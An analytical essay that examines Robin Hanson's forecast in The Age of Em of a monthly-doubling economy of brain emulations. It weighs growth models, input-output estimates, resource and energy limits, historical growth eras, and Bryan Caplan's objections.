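# Objections to the monthly-doubling emulation economy in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

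## What Hanson predicts and why copied workers would speed up growth

In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a future in which computer copies of human brains do almost all the work. He spends much of the book using standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out how this one new technology would affect everyday matters such as careers, cities, law and romance. World output has recently doubled about every 15 years, and Hanson expects the output of his future economy to double about every month.

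Hanson calls a copied brain an "em", short for emulation. To make one, engineers would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the em responds to what it sees and hears much as the original person would, so people could talk to it, train it and give it a job. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares this to software emulators, which let an old program run on a new computer even though nobody has worked out how the program works. Ems in the book are also black boxes, which their owners can copy, pause, erase, run at different speeds and tweak in a limited set of ways, but cannot redesign. Hanson guesses that ems will arrive within a century or so, before de novo AI (AI that people write or train instead of copying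 from a brain).

### The prediction and its conditions

Hanson's monthly doubling is one estimate from a wide range. He writes, "I choose an economic doubling time of 1 month", as a concrete estimate to use in the rest of the book. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist and the main critic of the figure, quotes that sentence in his 2016 review for Econlib, along with Hanson's range of "month, week, day, or even faster". Another passage, which Scott Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, includes a slower rate, with an economy that might double every year, month, week or day. Hanson's summary of the growth chapter gives "a few weeks".

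If output doubles every T years, its continuous annual growth rate g is 0.693/T, because e^(gT) = 2.

| Doubling time | Growth rate g, per year | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.046 | 150 years |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 10 years |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 10 months |
| 1 week | 36 | 10 weeks |
| 1 day | 253 | 10 days |

FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* reports that Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive growth" to mean growth of at least about 30% a year, a doubling every two to three years. Hanson's working figure, a doubling every month, is about thirty times as fast. He expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time and does not try to predict what follows, but even one year of monthly doubling would multiply output by 4,096.

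Hanson bases these predictions on the assumptions that ems are cheap to make and work in competitive markets with low regulation. He says in his talk that he assumes such markets because supply and demand is the economist's best tool, and it presupposes many buyers and sellers, few rules and nobody in charge. He picks the numbers in his scenario either because they seem most likely or because they are simple enough to support further analysis, and both reasons may have influenced his choice of a round one-month doubling time. When Caplan objected that zoning and other bottlenecks would hold growth far below that rate, Hanson replied that the book is "mainly about what happens once those obstacles are overcome" (reprinted in Caplan's second Econlib post, 2016). Hanson is therefore predicting how an em economy would grow once it is running, without setting a date by which the world must reach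 that point.

Hanson gives a numerical estimate of how useful his analysis will be, but not of how likely monthly doubling is. According to Alexander's *Book Review*, he expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations given his key assumptions, and in at least 10% without them. These estimates cover all the book's separate guesses, many of which are unrelated to growth, so they can't be used to derive a probability of monthly doubling.

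### Why more machines are not enough today

The case for much faster growth starts from the fact that skilled workers now multiply far more slowly than machines, since each worker has to be raised and trained. In a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. But machines are worth little without people to use them. A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains a little from an eleventh lathe and next to nothing from a hundredth.

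Economists usually write this down as

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to capital. A common textbook value is one third.

If L and A stay fixed, doubling the number of machines, K, multiplies output by the cube root of two, a gain of only 26%. Doubling output takes eight times as many machines, each yielding a quarter of what it did at the start.

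This matters for growth because new machines are part of output. If people reinvest a share s of output, and old machines wear out at a yearly depreciation rate, capital grows at s·(Y/K) − depreciation. With L fixed, Y/K falls as capital piles up, until all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. Only more workers or better technology can start it again. The number of people has not been doubling every 15 years, as Hanson points out in his talk, so most industrial growth has had to come from making better machines.

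### What changes when factories can make workers

An em is a file plus the computer that runs it. Once somebody has trained one em for a job, another worker with the same skills costs one more computer and the energy and cooling to run it. Employers would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than its hardware cost. Hanson estimates that competition among the copies would push wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Labour would no longer be a fixed input, because the same kind of factory that makes the machines would also make the workers.

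In the formula, let labour grow in step with capital, so that L = c·K for some constant number c of workers per unit of capital. Then

Y = A·K^a·(c·K)^(1−a) = A·c^(1−a)·K

The two exponents add up to one, K comes out to the first power, and Y/K is now a constant, A·c^(1−a). Capital, labour and output all grow at

g = s·(Y/K) − depreciation

and this rate does not fade as the economy gets bigger. Economists call this an AK model, and it is the one that Hanson names in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. The ems' own computers have to come out of the same output, so K must include them. That makes Y/K smaller but leaves it constant.

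A reader of Caplan's review wondered what such an economy would produce every month, and for whom. Hanson replied in the Econlib comments that it is a subsistence economy, which mostly produces what its members need to exist, in this case computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. This also affects s, because an economy that spends little on anything but its own upkeep and expansion could reinvest a much larger share of output than ours does, although energy and cooling are running costs that don't add capacity.

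People who model the effect mostly agree on its direction. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that automating all production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate. They call the result robust, and it does not depend on the machines being ems.

The requirement that the exponents add up to one is a weak point, though, because the formula leaves out land and raw materials, which factories cannot copy. Hanson grants that these would eventually run short but thinks ems have enormous room to grow first. If such fixed inputs carry a weight of 5%, doubling machines and ems together multiplies output by 1.93 instead of 2. After ten doublings of capital, Y/K has fallen by about 30%, and the doubling time has stretched from one month to about six weeks. That slowdown would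 seriously undermine a theory of steady growth over centuries, but it is a modest correction for an era of a year or two, provided the weight really is that small.

### What a month requires

Monthly doubling means g = 8.3 per year. In the most favourable case, the economy reinvests everything and nothing wears out. Y/K must then be 8.3 per year, so the capital stock must produce its own value in 1/8.3 of a year, or about six weeks. This is longer than the doubling time because growth compounds, with new machines and ems starting work at once and helping to make the next ones. If the economy reinvests only half of its output, the time falls to about three weeks. If it reinvests everything but its capital loses value at a rate of 100% a year, the time falls to about five and a half weeks.

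The capital stock of a rich country today is worth very roughly three years of its output, so Y/K would have to rise about 25-fold. Adding workers to each machine raises Y/K, but less than proportionally. With a at one third, and leaving aside the cost of the ems' hardware, a 25-fold rise by that route alone takes 125 times as many workers per unit of capital. Copyable labour is therefore a reason to expect faster growth that would not fade quickly, but it does not determine the rate. Once labour is plentiful, growth is limited by how fast the capital stock can reproduce itself, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates that speed for current production methods.

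Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which the number of intelligent machines grows as fast as the demand for their labour. The model ignores depreciation and assumes that new capital is ready for use as soon as it is ordered, both of which favour fast growth. With parameters that Hanson considered conservative, the doubling time of output fell from 16 years to 18 months. Raising the weights of the inputs by a fifth brought it below six months. Reserving a small set of jobs for humans, with a weight of 5%, lengthened the doubling time from 18 months to 27.

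These doubling times are longer than a month largely because the exponents in that model add up to 0.77 rather than one. Adding inputs therefore cannot sustain growth, which depends instead on technology, above all on computer prices that halve every two years. Hanson also tried versions in which technology improves with accumulated experience. In those, small changes in the weight of human labour had drastic effects, and beyond a certain point growth kept accelerating and had no steady rate. He set those versions aside to stay conservative. The paper does not explain where the one-month figure comes from.

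### More ems, not better ideas or faster thought

In the AK model, output grows even without innovation, because capital (K) and labour (L) can multiply while technology (A) stays constant. This is what Hanson means when he writes that em growth depends more on increasing inputs, and that innovation matters less to ems than to us. In his 2001 paper, general technology improves by 1% a year, which would directly add only 0.01 to an annual growth rate of 8.3. He still thinks innovation matters greatly. One reason is that output per unit of capital (Y/K) is proportional to A in the model, so doubling A would double the output available for reinvestment from each unit of capital. Hanson also expects stronger competition and the larger role of computers in the economy to speed up growth, but he gives most of the weight to labour that can be made in factories.

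Ems can think much faster than people, but Hanson writes that their speed should not much increase economic growth, and he counts the belief that it would among the myths about growth. Many readers would still put speed first among the reasons for faster growth. Alexander does so in passing in his *Book Review*, where he writes that the economy will grow enormously once firms can copy skilled labour, "especially labor you can run at a thousand times human speed".

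Hanson assumes that the hardware needed to run an em costs roughly in proportion to the em's speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. One em at 1,000 times human speed therefore costs about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed, and does about as much work. A firm with a fixed budget for computers can buy many slow workers or a few fast ones, and L is about the same either way. A furnace also takes just as long to heat up when the em in charge of it thinks faster. Speed is useful in some jobs, such as managing many people, but it does not let a factory make its own equivalent in fewer days.

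Speed does change how fast the growth would seem to an em. The typical em in the book runs at 1,000 times human speed and lives through about 83 years in a calendar month. Its economy doubles once in that time, while ours doubles in about 15 years, so the world would seem to the em to change more slowly than ours does to us.

Hanson bases his estimate of a one-month doubling time on two pieces of evidence from outside the growth model. First, factories and machine shops today take about one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to those they contain. Second, farming economies grew faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies grew faster still. If an emulation economy outgrew industry by a similar factor, it would double every week to every month.

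## Whether factories, materials and energy could double every month

### Machine shops and 3D printers

Hanson's physical evidence for monthly doubling is how quickly machines can make more machines. Factories and machine shops, he says, need one to three months. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson notes that some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in 3 days of constant use. Such a printer could copy itself within a week if the other half came just as fast, or in about five weeks (3 + 30 = 33 days) if the other half took ten times as long. From these two examples, Hanson gets a range of weeks to months for present manufacturing.

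Hanson needs two more premises to extend this to the world economy. The first is that ems can staff new machines as fast as the machines appear, which follows from the ability to copy ems. The second is that everything else an economy runs on can multiply as fast as the contents of a machine shop.

Hanson's estimates for the machines themselves are reasonable, if somewhat fast. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, also gives printers an effective replication time of one to three months, but suggests months to a year for a typical machine shop or industrial park. The printer example is the weaker of the two because the half that the printer cannot make includes motors and electronics. Hanson's figure of "ten times longer" for other machines to make those parts is a supposition.

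The main objection is that a machine shop buys much of what goes into its output. Suppose a shop with $1 million of machinery ships $1 million of new machinery every two months. If $600,000 of each batch pays for steel, motors, controllers and electricity, the shop adds only $400,000, and it needs five months to add value equal to its own stock. The steel mills, chip plants and power stations that supply the rest must grow too, along with the buildings and sites. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists land, energy and capital among the inputs that are hard to accumulate quickly. Even the small self-copying machine shop that the engineer Carl Feynman proposed in *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine* (2024) would import "vitamins", components it cannot make, which are worth far more per kilogram than its steel.

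Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply, offers a rough check. American manufacturers add about $1 of value a year for every $2 of physical capital they hold. At that rate, they take about two years to produce value equal to their capital, compared with Hanson's one to three months.

### How fast a whole economy can copy itself

A better test counts what every industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion* does this for the United States. Its author, Damon Binder, trained as a physicist and works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. He combines government input-output tables for 2017, which list what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial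 Explosion* (2026), Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

Binder assumes that machines do all the work, that nobody consumes anything, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. If x stands for the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry, then

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the goods that replace its worn-out capital, and B the capital it must hold. The last term is the new capital that lets every industry grow at the same rate g. The highest g that satisfies the equation with no negative outputs is the von Neumann growth rate. If there is only one industry, and each dollar of its yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacement capital and needs 60 cents of capital, then 1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.6g, and g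 is 0.67 per year.

For the full set of industries, Binder finds these growth rates per year, with each row adding a cost to the row above:

| | Current plant use | Wartime running | Every hour of every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers at cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
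| Resulting doubling time | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, growing at 0.59 to 0.95 per year. Monthly doubling needs a rate of 8.3 per year, 9 to 14 times as fast.

These rates already assume an economy with the ideal mix of industries, in which construction and machinery make up over a third of output instead of about 6%, so today's economy would first have to shift toward that mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes about four years to double the first time and roughly half as long the second time. Consumption would slow growth further, to between 0.32 and 0.57 per year on one standard model of saving, although Hanson's subsistence ems would presumably consume less than that model implies.

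Binder's workers are AI systems in general, and ems could cost more to run. He assumes that matching one human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, the middle of a range spanning four orders of magnitude. An em has to model the brain's cells as well as do the job, so it may need computing near the top of that range or above it. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the wartime rate drops from 0.79 to 0.46. Commenting online as djbinder, he grants that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but he doubts they would stay that high for long.

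Hanson can be right about machine shops and still be far too optimistic about the economy. Binder later calculated how long each industry would take to make the amount of its own product needed, directly or indirectly, to double its capacity. With wartime running, and without offices and other capital that only human workers need, machine shops take 19 days, makers of machine tools take 29, and even oil and gas extraction takes only 41. Under the same assumptions, the economy as a whole grows at only 1.15 per year, so it needs about ten months to reproduce itself. A machine shop could double in weeks if it made only machine shops and others supplied its inputs. In the whole economy, machine makers also have to equip the mills, mines, power plants and builders as well as one another, and each of those industries has to supply all the rest.

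### Ore, oil and building time

Poorer ore slows growth only slightly. When the metal content of ore halves, miners have to dig and crush about twice as much rock, so the energy and capital needed per tonne of metal roughly double. Copper is the most serious case among the bulk metals. Its average grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and Binder estimates that an economy five times the present size would be mining ore at 0.25%, with twice the capital per tonne. But mining is a small part of the economy, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder finds that metal depletion lowers the annual growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

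Several doublings take years in Binder's economy but only months in Hanson's. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined is still in use. Doubling the capital stock three times, at its present copper content, would require another 5.6 billion tonnes, about as much as geologists think exists in all deposits, discovered and undiscovered. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper is bound up in ordinary rock minerals, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An em economy would therefore have to switch to other metals within its first few months.

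Oil would run out sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so an economy that grew fourfold, which takes two months at Hanson's pace, would exhaust most of what is left. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the wartime growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Replacing all fossil fuels would lower it to about 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, at the costs projected for 2030.

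Building times matter more the faster an economy grows. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple model to explain why. Suppose capital would grow at a rate r if it went to work at once, but each new piece has to wait for a time τ. Then

g = r·e^(−gτ)

because the economy has grown by a factor of e^(gτ) by the time the new piece is ready. In Binder's full model, a delay of six months for buildings lowers the wartime rate only from 0.79 to 0.68. In an economy that doubles every month, each month of delay doubles the productivity that capital must have. With no delay, capital has to produce its own value in 44 days, as the growth model in the previous section requires. With an average delay of one month it has 22 days, with three months five and a half days, and with six months about 16 hours.

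Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is close to the best current practice. Materials go into a building gradually, so the average piece sits unused for about half the construction time, or nearly three months here. Robot crews working day and night could build faster, but concrete and furnace linings would still have to cure, and chip plants would still need time to bring their processes under control. An economy that doubled monthly would therefore need structures that crews can put up in a few weeks, or would need to do most of its work without large structures.

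### How soon a power system repays its energy

Energy sets a separate limit on growth. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, it takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it, and an economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than 10% per day. By the same reasoning, doubling every month requires panels that generate that energy in under 44 days. Today's silicon panels take about a year, so an economy that ran on them could not double every month, even if steel and chips were free and management were perfect.

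Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last 25 years, however, and an economy that doubles in months has little need for panels that last that long. In his work on energy, Binder sketches a lighter system designed to last one year. Its panels are thin plastic films with two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, which crews would roll out and staple to the ground. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line included, the system takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. Once he includes the factories that make the parts, and the delays in building them, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days. Across all his designs, the doubling time stays between about 10 days and a month, even with up to 12 days of transport at every link of the supply chain.

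On these estimates energy does not rule out monthly doubling, although the slower designs would only just allow it. The estimates assume perovskite cells of a kind that nobody has produced in bulk, and a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but has run for only hundreds of hours in laboratories. They also cover only energy. In the calculation with 2017 production methods, free energy would raise the growth rate of the whole economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would hold it back. Binder thinks the next obstacle is more likely to be vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains, than mining or smelting.

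### What better technology would have to achieve

Some of the gap between Binder's first results and Hanson's monthly doubling can be closed without new inventions, because existing factories suit a world of expensive workers and low interest rates. In the third part of the series, Binder removes offices and other overheads, brings average plants closer to the best ones, and lets industries use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. He also lets them return to older methods. If labour costs almost nothing, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers can beat a modern mill with five, provided it uses much less machinery. Together these changes raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He doubts that existing or past methods could go much further, so new technology would have to make growth another four to eight times faster.

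Shrinking the machinery might make monthly doubling possible. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Feynman estimates that a machine shop at one-fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes speed up in proportion as they shrink. He names ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors as exceptions. The miniature economy would make mostly miniature machines until it was large enough to make full-sized goods. His estimate is close to Hanson's, but it covers only the machine shop, not the mines and power plants that supply it.

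Forethought goes further and argues that doublings could eventually take days or weeks. It starts from roughly a year per doubling with present technology, which is close to Binder's estimate. It then applies experience curves, which describe how costs fall as cumulative production rises. In many industries, costs halve after cumulative production has doubled between one and five times. For the economy as a whole, this takes about three doublings. If robots cost half as much to make, the same number of robots can make twice as many new ones in the same time, so their growth rate doubles.

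If output initially doubled every year, the growth rate would have to double about four times to pass Hanson's figure. If each doubling of the growth rate took three doublings of production, the economy would get there after twelve doublings of production, in about five and a half years. With one doubling of production per step it would take less than two years, and with five it would take more than nine. The experience curves therefore lead to monthly doubling, but in the middle case only after output has grown about 4,000-fold. That is possible for humanoid robots, since manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 of them. Steel mills and power stations start from a far larger base and would run into limits of space and energy first. Forethought concedes that another type of capital with a less favourable curve could slow the growth in robots, and presents the analysis as a rough research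 note.

It uses animals to estimate the ultimate speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so self-copying systems with brains can multiply at roughly the speed Hanson has in mind. But rats, the more conservative example, already double more slowly than his economy. They also eat food that other organisms have grown, so the comparison leaves out the production of inputs, much as the machine shop example does.

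### How many doublings there is room for

Even a technology that can double every month will eventually fill the space and use up the energy available to it. A second year of monthly doubling would raise the multiple from 4,096 to about 16.8 million. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (2 × 10^13 watts), while Forethought puts the sunlight reaching Earth at 2 × 10^17 watts, which is 10,000 times as much. If energy use grew in step with output, then:

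- After eight doublings the economy would use about 5,000 terawatts. Panels like Binder's would yield about 6,000 if they covered all the land on Earth.
- After twelve doublings it would use about 80,000 terawatts, or 40% of the sunlight reaching the planet.
- After fourteen it would use more than all of that sunlight.
- After twenty-four it would use about 1,700 times as much.

Nuclear power would not avoid this limit, since almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Releasing another 80,000 terawatts on Earth would add about two-thirds to the heat the planet already absorbs from the Sun. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth would have to warm by some 35 to 40 degrees Celsius to radiate the extra heat into space.

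Hanson accepts that growth must end. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes a passage from his book in which another million years of growth at last century's rates would multiply the economy by 10^3000, which he thinks physically impossible. (A 15-year doubling time would give about 10^20,000, which strengthens his point.) His answer to nearer limits is that ems have ample room to grow and that their era will be short. If energy use per unit of output stayed constant, one year of monthly doubling would require less energy than the sunlight reaching Earth provides, but more than solar panels on land could collect. The planet could not support a second year of such growth.

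The economy could get around this limit if output grew faster than energy use, and Hanson expects em computers to help by relying heavily on reversible hardware. An ordinary chip erases information as it computes, and each erasure uses at least a certain minimum of energy. A reversible chip avoids most of the erasing, and it loses less energy per operation the more slowly it runs. Ems could then do more thinking with the same power, but factories would have to make more of these slower chips to support the same amount of thought. Reversible computing also wouldn't reduce the energy used in smelting, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum. An em economy could keep doubling for a second year only if most of its added output were computation, or something else that needs very little metal and heat.

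## Whether history, politics and coordination allow such a jump

### Three eras and the next one

No existing production methods could double a whole economy every month, so Hanson argues partly from the enormous jumps that growth has made before. *The Age of Em* divides the human past into three growth modes. The forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 1,000 years, and industrial output about every 15 years. Hanson uses population to measure forager and farmer output because both groups lived near subsistence. Each transition between eras took less time than one doubling in the earlier era. The rise of industry, which Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* dates from about 1600 to 1900, took under a third of a farming-era doubling. A transition that was equally fast relative to our 15-year doubling time would take about five years.

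Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 67 times as fast as farming. Fifteen years is about 780 weeks, so the same speed-ups applied to today's economy give

780/250 ≈ 3 weeks and 780/67 ≈ 12 weeks.

The book's own range from this method is "1 week to 1 month". The difference probably comes from the figure for industry. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. If x is the output of an old growth mode and y the output of a new one, his preferred formula for total output is

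(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The closer the parameter a is to zero, the more slowly the economy switches to the faster growth mode. For industry, Hanson found a = 0.094, a switch so gradual that the industrial mode would not outweigh the older one until 2020. On this view, a 15-year doubling time reflects an unfinished transition. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* puts the "real" industrial doubling time at about six years.

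| Way of fitting the past | Industrial doubling time | Past speed-ups | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures from the book | 15 years | 67 and 250 | 3 to 12 weeks |
| Three modes, gradual change to industry | 6.3 years | about 150 to 240 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Four modes added together | 15 years | about 4 to 270 | 3 weeks to 4 years |

The four-mode fit includes an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and industry. Hanson found it hard to interpret and preferred the three-mode fit, which also had a slightly smaller error. But the four-mode fit, which allows a next doubling time of four years, forecast better when he tested both using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the three-mode fit predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

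The three-mode fit has not done well since then either. It predicts that growth at the 2020 crossover would be the average of the old and new rates, about 5.5% a year and rising, but world output has been growing at about 3%. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the long acceleration of growth slowed during the twentieth century and has reversed over the past 50 years. This weakens the case for a six-year base. Without that base, the extrapolation gives doubling times of 3 to 12 weeks, which puts one month near the fast end.

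Hanson's estimates have also changed considerably. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of a later version of his growth-modes paper gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

### How much weight the past can bear

Ancient population figures are rough, but errors in them have a fairly modest effect on Hanson's extrapolation. His forager doubling time depends mainly on two estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one every 220,000 years. If one of the estimates is wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time changes by only about a fifth.

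The farming figure matters more. If the farming economy doubled every 2,000 years, both speed-ups are about 130-fold and the next doubling time is about six weeks. If it doubled every 500 years, the range for the next doubling time widens to between 11 days and five months.

The data are too poor to establish that growth within each era was steady, or that there were three eras at all. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, calls most pre-modern growth data extremely unreliable. He traces one widely used series, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He is arguing against a different theory, in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger, and he calls Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to it. But he thinks it more likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular and stayed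 below some rough ceiling. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, and that a model with so many adjustable numbers ought to fit better than a simpler one. Garfinkel replies that he sees no reason to expect a neat curve in the middle of a transition.

Hanson concedes that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor", but he has suggested a test of his model. If it is right, growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites finds of early stone-tipped spears and early settlements that fit this prediction, though a smooth acceleration would fit Garfinkel's target theory just as well.

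Recent work on productivity also makes it harder to treat the industrial era as a single mode with a natural growth rate. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, with larger steps starting around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion across countries and periods. However, both papers concern productivity, the technology term A, and output in an em economy could grow exponentially even if A stayed constant.

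Even with perfect data, there would be only two transitions between the three eras. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz asks why anyone should expect two events to be part of a series that follows a simple formula. Ege Erdil replies that nobody can assume present growth will continue forever either, so a forecaster needs some model of how often such changes happen. Hanson also acknowledges how thin the evidence is. He calls his forecasts "clearly fantastic predictions", based on poorly understood regularities and a few data points, and the growth-rate comparison a weak clue.

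Hanson also attributes the predicted jump to a different cause than the past ones. He suggests that earlier eras grew faster because innovations spread faster, first through culture, then through settled trade and later through networks of specialists, but he expects em growth to come mostly from copying workers and machines. The history is therefore evidence that the growth rate can jump by a large factor, but it doesn't show how large a jump copying would produce. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth draws the suitably modest lesson that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase, because growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands.

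### The exchange between Caplan and Hanson

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan calls monthly or faster doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He allows that the 3D-printer argument has some superficial appeal, but says that hundreds of bottlenecks slow such growth in practice, and that zoning alone could be enough to slow it. He adds that even the friendliest governments have many regulations, especially for technologies that threaten the people in power, and that natural resources and good locations are scarce. If ems turn out to be bad at any crucial task, humans will have to do it at their usual pace. He gives the historical argument no weight. He reasons that almost all fantastic claims are false, so he starts with a near-zero prior (the probability he assigns before looking at the specific evidence) and finds nothing that would raise it much. He would be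 amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016). He writes that someone could have argued in the same way that bottlenecks would prevent the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably did delay both eras, but people eventually overcame them. He accepts that our economy tolerates many delays that an em economy would have to cut, and that regulation would postpone its start. But he doubts that the obstacles could last forever when removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world. He also suspects that in 1850 Caplan would have given manned flight a very low prior probability.

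Farming and industry also faced bottlenecks, so the comparison with them is a good answer to the objection that bottlenecks exist, but it is a weaker reason to expect another jump to succeed. Hanson writes in the book that ancient Rome seems to have started an industrial revolution that failed, and that the next one came well over a thousand years later. People also had about three centuries to adapt their laws and institutions to industry, while Hanson's next transition would give them about five years.

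Caplan makes a stronger argument in his reply to Hanson. He writes that monthly doubling would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He can believe in a 1% chance of ems within a century, but thinks one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that they would then lead to monthly doubling. He thinks Hanson is mechanically applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed for. Caplan predicts that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

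Hanson later wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan seems to agree that standard models can predict much faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers. This understates their disagreement, since Caplan doesn't trust those models so far outside their usual range.

The one-in-a-million prior is hard to defend. Evidence would have to be a million times likelier if the claim were true than if it were false just to bring the odds to even. Caplan classes the claim with fantastic predictions, most of which fail. Counting changes in growth instead gives two enormous jumps in about 26 doublings of output in Hanson's series, or roughly one every 13 doublings. Two cases can't support a precise probability, and neither way of counting is obviously right, but a cautious person unsure which to use would not end up at one in a million.

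Caplan also applies his scepticism to much slower growth. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a short summary of his views, he says that the world economy will never double annually, much less monthly. Yet Binder's calculations allow a doubling time of 9 to 14 months with existing production methods, if machines do all the work. If today's growth rate of about 3% doubled, output would double roughly every 12 years. China's economy grew faster than that for about three decades, though largely by adopting methods that other countries had already developed. The evidence against monthly doubling is much stronger than the evidence against these slower rates.

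Caplan is probably right about his profession. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a paper in which two leading growth economists, Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, expect AI to raise output by about 4% by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. Their forecast depends on "weak links", tasks that hold back production because nobody has automated them yet. Hanson's scenario assumes ems that would remove many of these weak links, so the paper does not directly test it. But even people who expect explosive growth usually expect slower growth than monthly doubling. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu expect an economy that doubles every year or two.

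### Delaying fast growth or capping it

Hanson thinks obstacles would mainly delay the start of fast growth, whereas Caplan thinks they would keep growth slow. Which of them is right depends on the obstacle. A ban on ems only delays the start of fast growth until a government repeals it. A rule that makes every new factory wait for an inspection delays each doubling, so it limits the growth rate for as long as it lasts.

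The formula for building delays in the previous section, g = r·e^(−gτ), shows how strong this second effect is. Suppose capital could grow at r = 10 per year with no waiting, which is a little faster than Hanson needs. If every new unit then stands idle for a time τ while its owners wait for approval, the doubling time becomes:

| Wait for each new unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 25 days |
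| 1 week | 30 days |
| 1 month | 42 days |
| 3 months | 66 days |
| 1 year | 145 days |

Builders could avoid the idle time by applying for permits before they commit any materials. But if they applied a year ahead, the authorities would have to approve sites and power lines for an economy 4,096 times as large as the existing one.

This limits how far the best-known argument against regulatory obstacles applies here. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth from AI. They argue that the economic and military rewards would be so large that controls would work about as imperfectly as nuclear arms control. They also note that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s but failed to stop industrial methods from spreading. They find no compelling evidence that regulators could have substantially dampened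 earlier growth jumps rather than just delayed them.

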